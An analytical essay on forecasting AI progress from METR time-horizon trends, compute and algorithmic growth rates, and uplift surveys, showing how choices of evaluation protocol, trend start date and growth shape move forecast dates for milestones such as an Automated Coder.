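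Such products are reliable only if the rates come from the same models over the same dates. In the earlier example with k = 10, a rise of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to a 25-fold yearly increase in effective compute. An analyst who thinks compute grew 5 times a year will attribute the remaining factor of 5 to algorithms, while one who uses the rate of 9.5 for all notable language models will attribute a factor of only 2.6 to them. Either pair of rates gives 14 points a year, but mixing the pairs does not. Combining compute growth of 9.5 with algorithmic progress of 5 gives 16.8 points a year, and combining the compute rate of 4.2 for the ten largest models with algorithmic progress of 2.6 gives 10.4.

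Growth rates can be inconsistent even within one dataset. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer training (1.53). These rates multiply to 3.6, but the measured growth of compute was 4.2. The two differ because some models lacked one or more of the three figures. Using only models with all three gives 4.3.

Algorithmic gains may depend on compute growth, so matching the models and dates is not enough when compute growth is expected to change. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for Transformers, compute growth of 5 times a year adds a further efficiency gain of about 75% a year over LSTMs. If compute growth slowed to 2 times a year, that gain would fall to 27%. A forecaster who lowered the compute rate but kept the old algorithmic rate would then predict too much progress.

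## From trend to date: carrying protocol uncertainty into a forecast

A forecaster needs a target, a current level and a growth rate to turn a trend into a date, and all three depend on the evaluation protocol. Eight reasonable trend lines through largely the same METR results reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, at dates from April 2027 to July 2028. A forecaster who picks one line and reports only its error bars leaves out most of that spread.

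### A forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

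METR's other doubling times would have given very different medians. Extending the original suite's trend from Opus 4.5 to 31 December gives 26 hours using the trend since 2023 and 62 hours using the trend since 2024. The same two periods give 45 and 122 hours on the enlarged suite, which METR introduced two weeks after the forecast.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks after the forecast, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra noted that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was a horizon of over 100 hours, which requires the horizon to double about every 3.5 months from 12 hours.

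By November, according to Faisal, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. The result is at the upper edge of the January range, which had a one-in-five chance of being too low, so the January forecast didn't fail badly. Newer models may still score higher before the year ends.

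Part of the March error may come from the starting level. The shared-steepness curve puts Opus 4.6 at 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. At the same growth rate, that lower start leads to 69 hours by the end of the year. The rest of the error could come from slower growth or from METR's change of tasks in November. In January, Cotra had expected that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, but didn't allow for their effect. The March guess was explicitly about the kind of task in the old suite, so the November result can't show whether it was right.

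### The arithmetic of a date

If the doubling time is constant, the calculation is short:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. That is 14 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 27 months if each takes seven. The target date is therefore spring 2027 or spring 2028, counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

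The 2.3-fold error in level that ErnestScribbler considered would move the forecast date earlier or later by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay the date by 12 months at the faster rate, if the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons stays the same.

The forecast must count from the model's release, rather than from the date the evaluator published its horizon. The target is 2.1 doublings above 40 hours, which takes a little over seven months at the faster rate. GPT-6 Astra was already out in September, and counting from then gives April or May 2027. Counting from METR's publication in November would give July.

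### How published forecasts use the trend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to set the level of ability required.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how strongly the date depends on METR's protocol. The forecasters switched to the enlarged suite and added new models. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's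 moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The formula shows roughly how each change affected Kokotajlo's forecast. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. At 2,000 hours to a work-year, reaching a three-year horizon would take 12.3 doublings, and reaching a one-year horizon would take 10.7.

| Required 80% horizon | 5.5 months per doubling | 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 68 months | 49 months |
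| One year | 59 months | 43 months |

Together, the two changes shorten the forecast by 25 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 of those months, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. Kokotajlo's median moved by less, roughly a year and a half. Its new date of mid-2028 is over a year earlier than 43 months from February 2026. The full model differs from this arithmetic mainly because its doublings can get faster and because AI speeds up the research.

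By August the AI Futures Project considered time horizons a weak basis for the forecast, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and because people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up. It added two measures, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers). Each forecaster weighted the three measures, and the model combined the resulting dates.

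The simplest version of the uplift method applies the arithmetic of a time-horizon forecast to uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The wait would be 33 months if today's uplift were 1.2, near the top of the range in a METR study, and 13 months if today's uplift were 4, as Anthropic's employees reported in a survey.

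Uplift has protocol problems too. The five-month doubling time draws on two Anthropic surveys, about seven months apart, which reported uplifts of 1.25 and 4. The lower figure is a median among the heaviest Claude Code users in one survey, while the higher is a geometric mean from the other. Subtracting 1 from uplift also prevents a constant proportional bias from canceling. If employees overstated uplift by 20% in both surveys, uplift minus 1 rose 56-fold instead of 12-fold.

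Controlled trials may not be a better source, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its own trial design as now unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work.

All three measures gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters for each. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception, and acknowledged that they may still have been biased towards their existing views.

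### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not use time horizons. Its author, Thomas Kwa, objected that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which determines whether horizon growth speeds up, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate that parameter well. The simpler model has eight parameters instead of 33.

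Two equations describe it:

f = σ(v · ln(CS/E))

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

In the first equation, f is the share of AI research and development that AI can do. It rises with the product of computing power C and software efficiency S, and reaches one half when that product equals E. With a larger v, the same gain in ability automates more work. In the second equation, L is human labour. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the remaining share, 1 − f, so software improves faster. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and a larger β makes further improvements harder to find.

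Kwa gave most parameters a range, such as 25% to 50% for the share automated in January 2026 and 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v. In a sensitivity analysis, only β and v changed the date by much. But Kwa fixed the initial rate of algorithmic progress at a factor of 5 a year, despite naming the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties about timelines.

A simplified calculation shows how much that omission could affect the forecast date. Suppose C grows 2.6-fold and S fivefold every year, with no speed-up from automation and no later slowdown. Going from 37.5% automation to 99% then takes 5.7 years when 1/v is in the middle of its range. It takes 7.1 years if S grows threefold a year instead, and 4.5 years if S grows tenfold. Those rates are well within the range of published estimates, so the fixed parameter could move the date by more than two years.

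| Forecast | Treated as uncertain | Fixed or taken from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Current doubling time, whether it shortens, the horizon an Automated Coder needs | METR's enlarged suite, with its scaffolds, token budgets and scoring |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Which of three measures to trust, current uplift and its growth, the uplift an Automated Coder brings | The definition of an Automated Coder, and progress as fast as is technically feasible |
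| METR, February 2026 | Share of work already automated, v, the returns to labour and computing power, β | Initial algorithmic progress, growth in computing power and staff |

The latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project rely even less on time horizons. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's report on Anthropic. They read the report as showing that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

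Their simple methods extrapolate from research judgment, self-reported uplift and Anthropic's automation figures. Most of the resulting dates fall in the second half of 2027, but the one based on uplift is mid-2028. Even in their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain, but a distribution that assigned so little probability to a plausible result was probably too narrow.

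### Eight lines through the same results

A multiverse analysis repeats a calculation under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. A specification curve is a chart that sorts those results and shows the choices behind each one. Social scientists use both to check whether a finding depends on one convenient choice. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis is a small example for human completion times.

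The forecaster first has to define the target. Suppose the question is when a public model's 50% horizon will reach 167 hours on software tasks like METR's, with one attempt per task and cheating counted as failure. This definition excludes protocols that measure something else, such as pass@4 or the 80% threshold. The forecaster still has to choose which of METR's suites to use, where to start the trend and how to treat an uncertain estimate for the newest model.

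Each row of the table is a new straight-line fit to the seven models that METR measured on both of its earlier suites, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Some rows add Opus 4.6, using either METR's standard estimate or the estimate from the shared-steepness curve. The original-suite lines stop at Opus 4.5, the last model in METR's January comparison.

| Suite | Models from | Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
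|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | 2025 | 12 h | 107 days | April 2027 |
| Enlarged | 2025 | Left out | 118 days | June 2027 |
| Enlarged | 2025 | 8 h 20 min | 121 days | July 2027 |
| Original | 2025 | Left out | 122 days | August 2027 |
| Enlarged | 2023 | 12 h | 133 days | September 2027 |
| Enlarged | 2023 | 8 h 20 min | 136 days | October 2027 |
| Enlarged | 2023 | Left out | 138 days | October 2027 |
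| Original | 2023 | Left out | 174 days | July 2028 |

Seven of the eight dates fall within about seven months of each other. The exception uses the original suite and the longer period, which includes GPT-4. Changing the suite moves the date by nearly nine months if the trend starts in 2023 but only two if it starts in 2025. Varying one choice at a time from a single preferred protocol could miss this, because a forecaster whose preferred trend starts in 2025 would conclude that the suite hardly matters.

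### Drawing the level and the slope together

Many forecasts sample the current horizon and the doubling time independently. When both come from a fitted trend, this usually makes the range of forecast dates too narrow, because their errors are related. A least-squares line pivots around the average date of its points, so a steeper line is also higher at the recent end. Both errors therefore move the forecast date in the same direction.

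The first and last rows of the table show the size of the problem. In February 2026, the fastest line stood at 10.6 hours and the slowest at 4.7. The four possible pairings give these waits from that month:

| Level in February 2026 | Doubling every 107 days | Doubling every 174 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6 hours | 14 months | 23 months |
| 4.7 hours | 18 months | 29 months |

Only the 14-month and 29-month figures come from actual fits, and they differ by 15 months. The mixed pairs of level and slope give figures only five months apart, and no protocol in the table produces those pairs. A simulation that draws levels and slopes independently would produce the mixed pairs as often as the real ones.

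To keep each protocol's level and slope together, the forecaster can draw a whole protocol at random according to its weight, resample the tasks and models, refit the line and read off the date. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of dates that reflects both uncertainty about the protocol and chance variation within each one. Some protocol effects can't be estimated from public data, such as the effect of a much larger token budget on METR's tasks. For these, the forecaster has to add an assumed change in level and slope, again as a pair, because one protocol change can affect both. AISI's larger budget raised the newest horizons and also steepened the trend.

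Errors in human completion times need separate treatment because they matter for some forecasts and not for others. If METR's times are all too long by the same factor, a forecast of when its chart will reach 167 hours, or one month of work, needs no correction. But a forecast of when models will do work that really takes a person a month needs a later date than the chart suggests.

### Adding doubt about the growth shape

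All eight lines assume a constant doubling time, but the shape of growth matters more the further away the target is. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the accelerating curve reaches a one-month horizon ten months before the straight line does. It reaches a horizon of 125 years, which Moss considers as a possible requirement for an Automated Coder, 31 months before the straight line.

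Past data can't determine how much weight to give each growth shape. A forecaster might expect growth to speed up because AI now helps with AI research. Cotra wrote in November that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Growth might instead slow when companies can no longer increase spending on computing power so quickly. The measuring scale could also bend on longer tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does on short ones. Forecasters should therefore state the weights on growth shapes separately from those on protocols, so that readers can change them.

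With these pieces, a forecaster can estimate how much each source of uncertainty contributes to the forecast's total uncertainty. The example below is for real month-long work of the kind in METR's suites. It gives the eight lines equal weight, treats a 2.3-fold error in human times as one standard deviation, and converts that error to months using a 131-day doubling time. For the growth shape, it gives equal weight to a steady line and an accelerating curve. It assumes a gap of six months instead of ten because the ten-month gap applies to a date nearly three years past the data, and this target is only about a year and a half past it.

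| Source of doubt | Standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among the eight lines | 4.3 months | about a third |
| Systematic error in human times | 5.2 months | about a half |
| Steady or accelerating growth | 3 months | about a sixth |

If the three are independent, their variances add, giving a combined standard deviation of 7.4 months. The average date of the eight lines is mid-September 2027, and allowing for acceleration brings it forward to June. The true uncertainty is larger, because the example leaves out chance variation within each fit and the effects of budgets and scaffolds.

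The shares also indicate which research would help most. For this target, timing more people on long tasks could reduce the uncertainty more than settling on a suite and starting date. For a forecast of METR's chart itself, human times don't contribute to the uncertainty, and the choice of line accounts for about two thirds of the variance. For a much more distant target, the shape of growth would be the main source of uncertainty.

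### Are the weights arbitrary?

No formula determines how much weight each protocol deserves, so a critic can say that the final distribution only reflects the forecaster's opinions. A forecast from a single protocol is open to the same criticism, because it gives that protocol 100% of the weight and the others none. If the forecaster states the weights, readers can at least change them and see how the forecast changes.

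In this example, changing the weights has only a modest effect on the average date. The average is late July 2027 if the four lines that start in 2025 get 80% of the weight, and early November if they get 20%. Those dates are three and a half months apart, compared with 15 months between the earliest and latest lines. The weights matter more for the tails, such as the chance that the target comes before mid-2027.

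Weighting every row equally favours the enlarged suite, which gets 75% of the weight because six of the eight rows use it. Adding another minor correction to that suite would raise its share further. A better method is to assign weights to the choices first and then divide them among the rows. Giving each suite half the weight would move the average date back by a month and a half. However, METR considers the enlarged suite better, which is a good reason to give it more weight.

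New results can then revise the weights. For mid-September 2026, the fastest line in the table predicted a horizon of 45 hours and the slowest predicted between 11 and 12. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours is much closer to the fastest line's prediction, but METR measured it on new tasks, and the public figure is rough. If the figure's error has a standard deviation of one doubling, the result is about five times as likely under the fastest line as under the slowest. That is enough to reduce the slowest line's weight substantially, but not to discard the line.

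Lifland and colleagues updated their full model similarly, keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. With a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because it implied slower growth between the two months. A filter can therefore be sensitive to a single observation. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so a filter should keep histories across that range, weighted by the plausibility of each value.

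### When the target is wrong

Averaging over protocols can't correct an error they all share. All eight dates in the table are based on self-contained software tasks with automatic scoring, so they could agree exactly and still be years off as forecasts of when AI can take over research that needs judgment. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data raises this problem. A 33-fold gap would add nearly two years to the forecast even if growth were equally fast.

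The mismatch can also go the other way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need little original thought. Even one work-year is 50 times the horizon of one working week reported for METR's new suite, a difference of 5.6 doublings. A company that mostly translates old code between programming languages might therefore reach its target long before METR's trend does.

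Forecasters should give a separate date for each kind of work instead of averaging the dates. If AI reaches some milestone in 2027 on easily checked software work and in 2033 on work that needs judgment, the average, 2030, is wrong for both. Each date should come with the conversion from time horizons on METR's tasks to horizons on that kind of work. An employer could estimate this conversion by running several generations of models on a sample of its own tasks and checking whether the ratio of the models' horizons on those tasks to their horizons on METR's stays constant.

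Some targets may have no position on the scale, as the AI Futures Project suspects is true of the Automated Coder. Refitting the trend then can't give a date, so the forecaster has to reserve some probability for the model being wrong. Brendan Halstead did this in August, lowering the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.
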